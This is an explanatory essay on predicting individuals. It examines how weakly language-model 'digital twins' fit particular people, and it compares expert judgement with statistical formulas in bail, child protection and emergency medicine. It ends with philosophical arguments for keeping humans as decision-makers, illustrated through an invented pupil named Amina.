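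*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. The researchers gave the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, either a person's full profile, 14 demographic facts, or nothing about the person, and compared the results with random answers.

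| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833 for that question. By this measure, the 500 answers added almost nothing to the 14 demographic facts, and the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. Even a model with no information about the person scored almost as well.

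The correlation instead measures whether people who give higher answers than others also have twins who give higher answers than other twins. The full profile does improve this. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is still one point off, but the second pair are in the right order. That might be enough for an employer who only wants to rank candidates, but a correlation of about 0.2 means that the twins' answers account for roughly 4% of the variance in people's answers, which is little to base a ranking on.

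### Predicting the question or the person

A twin can look accurate just by predicting how people in general answer a question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language-model twins with a rule that always predicts the other participants' average answer. The rule scored higher than the twins in all four data sets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

This comparison may be a little unfair to the twins. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), which tests GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, leaves out baselines of this kind because they require real people's answers to the new question, which someone building a twin to avoid running a survey wouldn't have. The objection has less force for a school, which usually has its former pupils' outcomes and could work out the average in minutes. And if the aim is to show that a model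 has captured something about an individual, the model should at least beat a rule that ignores the individual.

Ahn and colleagues then looked only at how each person's answers differed from the average. Some of that difference is random, since people don't always give the same answer twice, and no model could predict it. The researchers estimated how much was random using one data set in which about 2,000 people had answered the same questions again roughly four weeks later. About 61% of the variation was stable and 39% was noise.

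Most of the stable part was specific to the question. Few people give high answers to everything. A person may like jazz more than most people do and coriander less, and knowing one of these preferences is little help in predicting the other. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4.1, recovered only about 10% of this person-specific signal from people's profiles. Their own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. A twin is supposed to answer questions the person has never been asked, so it can't be expected to reach 58%. But the figure does show that most of what the model missed was real and not random. It also suggests that asking Amina is a simpler way for a school to find out what she thinks.

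Missing information explains only part of the failure. Ahn and colleagues gave the same profiles to an ordinary regression, which explained about 15% of the variation around the average, against 5% for the language model. The regression had an advantage because it had also learned from other participants' answers to each question, which the language model never saw. Still, the profiles evidently contained useful information that the language model didn't extract.

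Further training on human answers did not help models fit individuals either. It raised the spread of their predictions on one set of questions from 63% to 93% of the spread in real people's answers. But both of the retrained models that Ahn and colleagues examined captured less of what distinguishes one person's answers from another's than they had before, which shows that a model can produce a realistic range of answers and still assign the wrong ones to actual people.

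### A pull towards the typical member of a group

The mistakes follow a pattern. For *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, using a round that covered 28 countries. They gave each participant's profile to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and asked the models 15 questions about attitudes such as political trust and immigration.

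People's profiles explained 19% of the variance in their real answers, compared with 62% for Gemini's answers and 47% for GPT-5-mini's on the same scale. The models' answers therefore depended far more on background and values than real people's did. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with an estimate of the typical answer for each profile, compared with 0.44 for the real participants' answers. Their correlations with the answers of the particular people they were imitating were only 0.28 and 0.26.

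The simulated participant was therefore more typical of her profile than the real participant was. This is close to what Bjerring and Busch mean by a statistical individual, except that the simulation answers in the first person and so sounds like a particular person. Running the model again doesn't recover the real person's differences from her profile, since the variation between repeated runs was only 12% as large as the human variation that the profile couldn't explain.

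Opinion polling shows how this affects members of a group. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to create twins of its survey participants and rerun three of its polls. The results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points, according to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026). Of the simulated Hispanic adults, 97% said they were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 42% of real Hispanic adults. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a group total, so a small gap would have proved little about how well the model fit each person. A gap of 55 points means the model was wrong about a great many of them.

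Pew Research Center also tried GPT-5.1, and its *Appendix B* (2026) shows that the two models came close to the real results on partly different questions. Two systems can therefore be wrong about the same people in different ways, as the two invented dropout models were.

When a model's predictions lean towards the typical person, they are least accurate for people at the extremes. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) had four models read the Facebook posts of 125 people and then fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. The test scores five traits from 1 to 5. For openness to experience, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and only 0.2 for the most open quarter. Two of the smaller models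 had a slightly lower average error than GPT-4, 0.47, without reading any posts.

Longer texts didn't reliably improve the predictions. The models in this study are old or small (GPT-4 and versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters), so their error rates shouldn't be treated as current. Di Cursi and colleagues accept that newer models may do better.

Newer models have not generally removed the pattern, though. When Peng and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, the twins did not improve. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several openly available models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on tasks from the same pool of participants. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 72%, but the correlations across people for individual questions were mostly below 0.30. The models also tended to guess too high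 for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones.

### Better results from interviews

The most favourable results come from Park, Zou and colleagues (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, 2024). An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with their life stories and asking follow-up questions. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money. The first version of the paper reported that simulations based on the interviews matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Peng and colleagues objected that outsiders couldn't judge this figure without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

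A revised version removes questions that overlap substantially with the interview and uses Claude Opus 5.5, which is far newer than the models in most other studies of twins. It measures how often the simulation picks the person's exact answer. Always choosing the most common answer is right 59.3% of the time. Even with this model, demographic facts raise that only to 60.4%. The interview raises it to 69.4%, other survey answers to 69.3%, and the two together to 72.8%. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

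So the best simulation gets about two thirds of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to the rate at which people repeat their own answers. It does fit individuals, which contradicts any general claim that language models can only reproduce averages or stereotypes. Accuracy rose by more than 12 points with the same model, so the gain must come from the information the model was given.

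Claude Opus 5.5 is probably part of the reason these simulations did so much better than the twins of Peng and colleagues, but the subject of the questions seems to matter as well. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions, and someone's life story or other survey answers often bear directly on those. Ahn and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their much weaker twins. Nearly all of the person-specific signal that the model recovered came from ten questions about government policy, although people's answers to the other 29 questions were just as stable.

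The economic games fit this explanation, because the richer information didn't help Park and colleagues predict how people would play. The average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and surveys, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games themselves. The simulated players also behaved more like textbook profit-seekers than the real ones did. What people say about themselves evidently helps a model predict what else they will say, but it helps much less in predicting what they do when money is at stake, and schools and employers mostly want to predict what people will do.

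A language model isn't always necessary for the gain either. Park and colleagues trained a conventional method, which combines many small decision trees, on demographics and survey answers. It reached 72.6%, practically the same as Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and surveys. The language model is more useful when a question is new, because the conventional method needs other people's answers to the question it predicts. That advantage may disappear when an organisation already has thousands of past cases.

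### When circumstances change

Amina's situation has changed once and may change again, so the school would like to know how she would respond. *HugAgent*, developed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, tests this kind of prediction. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), the researchers interviewed 54 people about public healthcare, surveillance and housing, then asked models to predict each person's current views and their answers in new hypothetical situations.

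The best accuracy for current views was 78%. For new situations it was 69%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the participants themselves were 86% consistent after two weeks. Interviews at first raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 40% to 63%. Further rounds of interviews did not reliably improve accuracy, and one model's accuracy fell from 62% to 59% as they were added. With only 54 participants, small differences like this one could be chance.

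On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether someone's opinion would change only 49% of the time. When it correctly predicted a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. An interview can show what matters to a person without showing how much it would take to change her mind, and she may not know that herself until it happens. Amina could truthfully tell a model that she wants to finish school and that her family comes first, but the model couldn't predict from that what she would do if her mother fell ill again during her exams.

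## Whether people notice what the data leave out

Predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge were weak, so someone who knows the child could possibly do much better. Amina's teacher might, because she knows about the illness. But she may also react to things that have nothing to do with whether Amina will finish school, such as an argument they had last week.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges who decide whether to release defendants and on the tools that predict reoffending. The tools use recorded facts such as age and criminal record. A judge can also use unrecorded facts, such as signs of remorse, but tiredness or a defendant's manner can affect the judge's prediction too. If the judge and the tool use the recorded facts equally well, the judge predicts better only if the unrecorded facts improve the prediction more than the distractions worsen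 it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons of judges with these tools have mixed results. Experiments can give people and software the same task, but they simplify the information a judge would have in court. In studies of real courts, judges have that information, but researchers must estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

### The broken-leg case

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compares two ways of predicting what a person will do. An expert can weigh the information in their head (clinical prediction), or a formula or table can combine it (statistical prediction). Meehl imagines a formula that gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema this evening, but the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare, and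 anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction.

Meehl thought the broken leg example supports human overrides less than it seems to, because a broken leg is an unusually good reason to depart from a formula. Anyone can recognise one without expertise, and almost everyone who has just broken a leg stays at home. Experts usually override a formula for much weaker reasons. A teacher might sense that a pupil has lost heart, which is hard to check and only loosely connected to leaving school. Amina's case is also less clear than the professor's, because her teacher can confirm that her mother has recovered, but some pupils in that position still leave.

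If experts often spotted facts as decisive as a broken leg, they would beat formulas that lacked those facts. In 1989, Meehl and the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so introduce more errors than they correct.

### Experts compared with formulas

In one of the earliest comparisons, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors each prisoner had and compared this tally with prison psychiatrists' predictions of who would succeed on parole. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the tally gave a prediction for everyone.

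Some psychologists objected to such methods on principle. Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. This is the reference class problem, but a parole board still has to decide. If a psychologist tells the board that this delinquent is different, the board needs to know how often such claims are right.

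Studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas are not encouraging. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl wrote that later studies had overwhelmingly agreed with the few available in 1954. He cited a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues, later published in 2000. By Meehl's account, no more than 5% of those studies showed the clinician to be more accurate. On average, though, the formulas were only about 10% more accurate, and in roughly half of the studies the two methods did about equally well.

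In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes considers how to predict one number from others, such as a graduate student's grade average from test scores and earlier marks. A formula with statistically optimal weights beats expert intuition at this task. Dawes argues that much cruder formulas do too, including ones that give every input the same weight.

These results are averages, so a minority of experts could do better than the formula. An expert could also know something useful that the formula lacks and still be less accurate overall, if their inconsistency reduces accuracy more than the extra knowledge improves it.

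### Noise, and formulas that imitate an expert

Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, by different people or by one person at different times. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. The court's rota gave the judges comparable cases, but their release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, so a defendant's release could depend on which judge was on duty.

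One person's judgements also vary. Eren and Mocan found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost (cited in Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023, *Auditing for Human Expertise*).

Because a formula always gives the same output for the same inputs, it can predict better than an expert even when it only imitates that expert. Suppose a head teacher has rated several hundred pupils' risk of leaving school. A statistician works out how much weight she gave, on average, to attendance, marks and other factors, and uses those weights to rate new pupils. The formula reflects her general beliefs, including the mistaken ones, but not her inconsistency from day to day.

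For example, suppose the formula's ratings correlate at 0.5 with whether pupils leave, and at 0.8 with the head's own ratings. If everything in her ratings that the formula can't reproduce is noise, her ratings correlate with whether pupils leave at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the formula that imitates her predicts this better than she does.

Some of what the formula can't reproduce may instead come from things she knows about particular pupils. If the correlation between this remainder and the outcome is *r*, her ratings correlate with the outcome at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × *r*. (The weight on the remainder is 0.6 because the squares of the two weights, 0.64 and 0.36, must add up to 1.) She beats the formula if *r* is above about 0.17. Her departures from her usual pattern have to contain enough real information for this, but she can still be wrong about some of the pupils she treats as special.

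### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a rule makes the right decision in 70 of 100 cases. A reviewer overrides 15 of its decisions, correcting 5 errors and introducing 10 new ones. Only 65 decisions are now right, although the reviewer can point to five people the review helped. When there are only two options, every override either corrects an error or creates one. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides correct an error.

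Suppose a rule is right in 70% of cases. A reviewer who overrode it in randomly chosen cases would correct an error only 30% of the time. To be right more than half the time, she needs a reason that comes up more than 2.3 times as often in cases the rule gets wrong as in cases it gets right. If the rule is right in 90% of cases, the reason must come up more than nine times as often. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a teacher's hunch may not. As a rule becomes more accurate, a reason that once justified overriding it may no longer be good enough.

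Whether overrides help also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a school decides that failing to give a mentor to a pupil who then leaves is four times as bad as giving one to a pupil who would have stayed anyway. If all 15 overrides add a mentor, the 5 corrections prevent 20 units of harm and the 10 mistakes add 10, so total harm falls by 10 even though fewer decisions are right. If all 15 take a mentor away, the 5 corrections prevent only 5 units and the 10 mistakes add 40, so total harm rises by 35.

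With these costs, a pupil should have a mentor if the chance of leaving is above 20%. Amina's score of 30% qualifies her, so her teacher should take the mentor away only if she has good reason to think the risk is below 20%. If reviewers keep adding mentors for pupils with scores between 20% and 30%, the school has probably set its threshold too high. Lowering it would give these pupils mentors without a review of every case.

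### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail is a good setting for testing whether overriding an algorithm helps, because the law gives judges a narrow aim. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. Kleinberg and colleagues had earlier found that an algorithm could substantially outperform bail judges working alone. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges who see an algorithm's recommendation can improve on it.

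The 62 judges handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, they received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also included information the algorithm didn't use, such as whether the defendant was homeless and a detailed description of the charges. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases.

A judge may override an algorithm just because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or committed new offences if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But because the rota assigned cases more or less at random, the researchers could estimate this from what defendants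 with similar scores did when their judges released nearly all of them.

The judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, though that figure is uncertain (the standard error is 14 points). Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone.

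The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The share fell to 5% against a more complex algorithm, modelled on the one that Kleinberg and colleagues developed. Luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between judges, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half (the correlation was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise).

The better judges had similar experience, political affiliations and legal training to the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often. The only clear difference was that former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Both groups used the recorded facts in almost the same way. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to sort them reliably into better and worse, so Angelova and colleagues treat their explanation of the differences as suggestive.

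The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used the other information. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither strongly predicted misconduct. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff that did predict it, such as a warning that the defendant posed a threat to others. In a survey, the weaker judges also attached far more importance than the better ones to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

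The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though such a case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

Angelova and colleagues also built models that imitated the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, as the statistician did for the head teacher. The weaker judges did worse than their models, but the better judges outperformed theirs, which suggests that the better judges were using real information when they departed from their usual pattern.

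Public pressure doesn't seem to make weaker judges better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct changed little, and the judges soon returned to their earlier habits.

These judges had little chance to get to know the defendants. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. A teacher who has known Amina for two years has much more to go on, so we can't apply the 90% figure to teachers. But the study shows that giving decision-makers extra facts and the power to override doesn't ensure that they use either well. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding that hiring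 managers made worse hires when they often overrode recommendations.

### Child protection workers and faulty scores

Evidence from child protection is more favourable to human discretion. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Software gives the worker a risk score calculated from the county's records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the software show some incorrect scores. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

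The workers evidently had some sense of when a score didn't fit the family, perhaps from the records or from what the caller told them. This is a useful safeguard because software breaks. But a "wrong" score here was one that differed from the score the software should have displayed. Noticing such a fault is easier than improving on a correctly calculated score, which is what Amina's teacher would have to do.

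### Patients who look identical to a formula

Comparing an expert's accuracy with a formula's can't settle whether the expert knows something the formula lacks, because noise may hide that knowledge. Alur and colleagues therefore developed a separate test and tried it on emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. They examined the records of 3,617 such patients at three American hospitals. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates each patient's risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and liver disease.

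Looking back, about 42% of the patients needed to be in hospital. They required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to come back after a doctor sent them home. The researchers compared the doctors' decisions with simple rules that admit every patient above a certain score:

| Who decides | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
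|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Rule: admit if the score is above 1 | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Rule: admit if the score is above 7 | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The rule with the higher cut-off makes the most correct decisions, but it would be dangerous. Of every 100 patients, it would send home about 11 who needed to be in hospital, while the doctors send home fewer than one. It would also avoid about 35 unnecessary admissions, so the doctors' approach is better if missing a patient is more than about three times as bad as admitting one unnecessarily. The rule with the lower cut-off is a stronger alternative because it misses only slightly more patients than the doctors do and sends home more of those who can safely leave.

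The test of the doctors' knowledge used 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. The researchers imagined swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair, so that if only one patient went home, it would be the other one. If the doctors knew nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, swaps should improve the decisions about as often as they worsened them. Swapping worsened the decisions in 42 pairs and improved them in only 2. It made no difference in the other pairs, often because doctors admitted most patients. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

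No formula could have told these patients apart using only the nine facts, so the doctors must have used information that the score lacks. Alur and colleagues mention that a doctor might ask about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score ignores them, and a patient's health record may not list them. The result shows that an expert can be less accurate than a simple rule and still know something that would improve it. A formula might be able to use the same information, since a hospital could add blood thinners to the score.

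### Using an expert's opinion as an input

A hospital would also like to know which patients a doctor should look at more closely. Grouping patients with identical records doesn't work well. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues sorted 2,893 of the same patients this way and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. They instead grouped patients whom no model in a family of simple models could usefully tell apart. This produced seven groups, each large enough to check whether the doctors' decisions predicted its patients' outcomes.

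The 100 pupils at Amina's school who have a score of 30% illustrate the method. Suppose the system's models can't distinguish between them, so a teacher marks 50 as at risk. Of these, 25 leave, compared with 5 of the other 50. The school could use the teacher's opinion as a new input and score the first group 50% and the second 10%. The average squared error would then fall from 0.21 to 0.17.

An opinion can be too weak to justify overruling a system and still be worth adding to it. If the teacher changed the prediction from "will stay" to "will leave" for the pupils she marked, she would correct 25 errors and create 25, leaving the total unchanged. But her opinion contains information that the school can use to decide which pupils to offer mentors.

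Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, prove that such a combination can beat every model in the family wherever the expert's opinion adds enough information. The method gives the opinion no weight where it adds no information. They tested the method on radiologists' assessments of whether patients' chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. The radiologists were no more accurate than the algorithms on average, but their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the researchers could identify these patients in advance.

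The method can also use opinions written in ordinary language, such as a doctor's notes, if a suitable model converts them into a prediction. A teacher could write that Amina's mother has recovered, and with several years of such notes, the school could learn how much they improve its scores.

It could never do this for a fact as rare as a broken leg, because there would be too few earlier cases to learn from. Someone still has to overrule the system then, and the school can judge that decision only by what the person knew at the time.

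## Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose Amina's school had a system that used everything her teachers know and was right about pupils as often as the best of those teachers. Many people would still want a person to decide what happens to her, and several philosophers and lawyers have tried to explain why.

Two invented decisions help to test their explanations. Amina has missed so much work that the school must decide whether she has to repeat the year. In one version, software reads her record and her account of her mother's illness, and decides that she must. The best teacher in the school would have made the same decision for the same reasons, but no member of staff looks at it before the letter goes out. In the other, the head teacher signs a list of pupils who must repeat the year, including Amina, without ever having opened her file.

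A good argument for human deciders has to explain what is wrong with the software's decision even though it is correct. It should also explain what is wrong with the head's signature, since Amina gained nothing from having a person make that decision.

### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that handing a grave decision to AI can degrade the person affected, even when human experts would have reached the same conclusion. This harm can occur without any mistake, whereas much of the debate about responsibility concerns whom to blame when a machine makes one.

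Susienka's argument relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect in 1977, the respect people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. A judge who sentences a defendant, or a doctor who decides on a patient's treatment, shows this respect by bearing the moral weight of the decision. For Susienka, this means understanding how the decision will affect that person's life, endorsing it as one's own judgement and telling the person. She thinks such a decision ought to trouble whoever makes it, even when it is right. She also thinks software can't bear this weight, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability. An AI court might treat all defendants the same without any judge having recognised them as people of equal worth.

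She is mainly concerned with relationships that already carry duties, such as a doctor's to a patient. A school's relationship with its pupils fits this description, but a bank's with a stranger who wants a loan fits it less well. She also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, but this repeats the demand for individual justice, and teachers generalise too.

On this account, the software's decision wronged Amina because nobody at the school faced what repeating the year would mean for her. The head's signature wronged her in the same way. Susienka doubts that a signature is enough to protect anyone's dignity, and quotes legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people who supervise such systems may take the blame for outcomes they only partly control.

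But a person can endorse a conclusion that software reached first. A teacher who is free to reject the software's conclusion could read Amina's file and the software's reasons, judge that repeating the year is right for her, and tell her so in person. If that counts as bearing the weight, the argument requires more than someone who explains the result afterwards, but it doesn't require a person to work out the answer alone. Susienka is sceptical of such arrangements because she expects that reviewers will rarely override the system and will feel less responsible for the people affected. Studies of real reviewers could test these predictions.

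It is harder to say whether respect depends on what goes on in the decider's mind. Suppose two teachers ask Amina the same questions, consider her answers with equal care and explain the decision in the same words, but one lies awake over it and the other sleeps well. It isn't obvious that the teacher who slept well showed Amina less respect. If both showed her equal respect, careful attention matters more than feeling the weight of the decision, and software might seem able to provide that attention. Susienka's view implies that attention from something that cannot regard Amina as an equal is not recognition. People who share that intuition will find the argument convincing, but it gives others little reason to change their minds.

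### A right to a human decision

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. He was alarmed that some people in medicine hoped to treat patients with improved versions. He concluded that computers should not take over certain human functions, however well they performed them. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) takes up this idea and asks whether people have a human right to have other humans make certain decisions about them. European data protection law already contains a qualified version of such a right.

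Tasioulas describes three duties that a right to a human decision might impose. An organisation might have to let people opt out of an automated procedure, let them appeal from it to a human, or not automate the decision at all, regardless of what they prefer. Traffic lights are probably too trivial for the right to apply. Candidates include decisions to imprison someone, to hire or dismiss them, or to admit them to university, though he claims no special authority to settle the list. He thinks the case is stronger when a decision seriously affects someone's interests or rights, and when it requires balancing values and reasonable people disagree about how to do so.

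The right to a human decision rests on the idea that how someone reaches a decision can matter as well as what they decide. Tasioulas gives the example of choosing a life partner, which people have reason to do themselves even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. He thinks a good court process respects rational autonomy, which is people's capacity to step back from their desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on their conclusion.

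Such a process includes a proper explanation. Tasioulas borrows a comparison from Plato's *Laws*, in which doctors who treat slaves prescribe by trial and error and explain nothing, while doctors who treat free citizens investigate the illness, discuss it with the patient and prescribe only with consent. A litigant who hears the judge's reasons can likewise check them against the law and challenge them. The reasons must both justify the decision and be what produced it. Tasioulas gives two examples of systems that may reach the right answer on grounds that would not justify it. One is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. The other is Lex Machina, a program that predicts the outcome of American patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms.

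The head's signature does not meet this requirement, because she has no reasons about Amina to give. The software's decision may meet it. We are assuming that the software relied on the same grounds as the best teacher, so if the school can find out what those grounds were and put them in plain words, it can give Amina a true explanation. Tasioulas allows that older kinds of AI, built from rules in ordinary language, might overcome the difficulty. The need for explanation is therefore a reason to avoid systems whose grounds nobody can establish, but it doesn't show that a human must decide.

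### Answering for a decision

Tasioulas argues that a judge can commit to upholding the law, and to a particular decision as the right application of it. She can then take responsibility for the decision and answer for it to the person it affects. He thinks this has value even for people who lose their case and believe the judge was wrong. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami would prefer the algorithm. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas criticises, sees a judge's oath and sense of responsibility only as ways to get good results.

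People are also responsible for automated decisions, since they choose the system, its training data and how to use it. Tasioulas accepts this, but he thinks their responsibility differs in kind from a judge's. A judge answers to the person in front of her for her decision about them, while the designers answer to everyone affected as a group, often for results they didn't foresee.

Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, make a related argument about the state. Their principle of public agency requires officials and institutions to take demonstrably reasoned action on the community's behalf in certain crucial matters. If a government enforced whatever instructions a machine-learning system produced for each citizen, its only real act would be to demand obedience. Citizens could not understand the content of those instructions as something their government had decided. The principle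 allows automation in less crucial matters, and it doesn't apply easily to a private employer, which doesn't act for a political community.

The head's signature makes her accountable, since Amina's parents can complain about her and the governors can discipline her. But it doesn't make her answerable, because if Amina asks why she must repeat the year, the head can only say that Amina's name was on the list.

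After the software's decision, the head could read the file and might give excellent reasons for the result, but nobody at the school would have acted on those reasons in Amina's case. That matters much less if the head can still reverse the decision. Once she has heard Amina's objections and chosen to uphold it, the decision is hers and she can answer for it. The argument therefore allows software to decide first, provided that before the new school year begins Amina can reach someone with the authority to change the result, rather than a member of staff who can only read out the software's reasons.

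### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that a judge should be someone who could stand in the place of the person they judge, which they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour could one day be a defendant, so the verdict is a form of self-rule by a community whose members can all judge or be judged. They accept that courts will be ready for robot judges once robots can also be defendants.

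In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. Tasioulas's description of mercy, as treating someone more leniently than they deserve out of charitable concern for them, helps to explain what that could mean. Sentencing guidelines can include grounds for mercy, such as repentance, so software could produce the same lenient sentences as a merciful judge. But it couldn't sympathise with an offender as one human being with another, so the sentence would differ in meaning, though not in length.

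In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, the legal scholar Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. It could then be necessary for human judges but not for machines. Suppose its purpose is to restrain cruelty by making judges imagine themselves on trial. Software has no cruel impulses, and a community could restrain the designers by making them live under their own system. To answer this objection, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson need to show that role-reversibility matters for its own sake.

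Role-reversibility requires that a judge could have been in the place of the person judged. If its defenders succeed, they have the clearest argument for a human decider. Software can't be made to repeat a school year, and having a teacher explain the decision afterwards doesn't fix this, because she didn't make it. But the head teacher who signed the decision meets the requirement, because she was once a pupil and could have had a sick mother, even though she never thought about it. Defenders would have to add that a judge must actually imagine being in the other person's place, which requires the kind of attention Susienka describes.

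Outside jury trials, decision-makers are also seldom subject to the kind of decision they make. Jurors return to ordinary life after the trial and could later be tried themselves, but a head teacher does not become a pupil again, and an immigration judge is unlikely to seek asylum. Managers are a partial exception, because most have a manager who can dismiss them.

### Losing the skill of judging

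Handing decisions to software may also harm the people who used to make them. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom, the ability to weigh the details of a situation and see what to do, comes from practice. Adults get much of this practice at work, when they decide whom to hire, how to discipline a pupil or whether to approve a loan. If software takes over these decisions, people may lose the ability, and they may then choose less well in private life too. That would be a loss even if the software made fairer decisions than they did.

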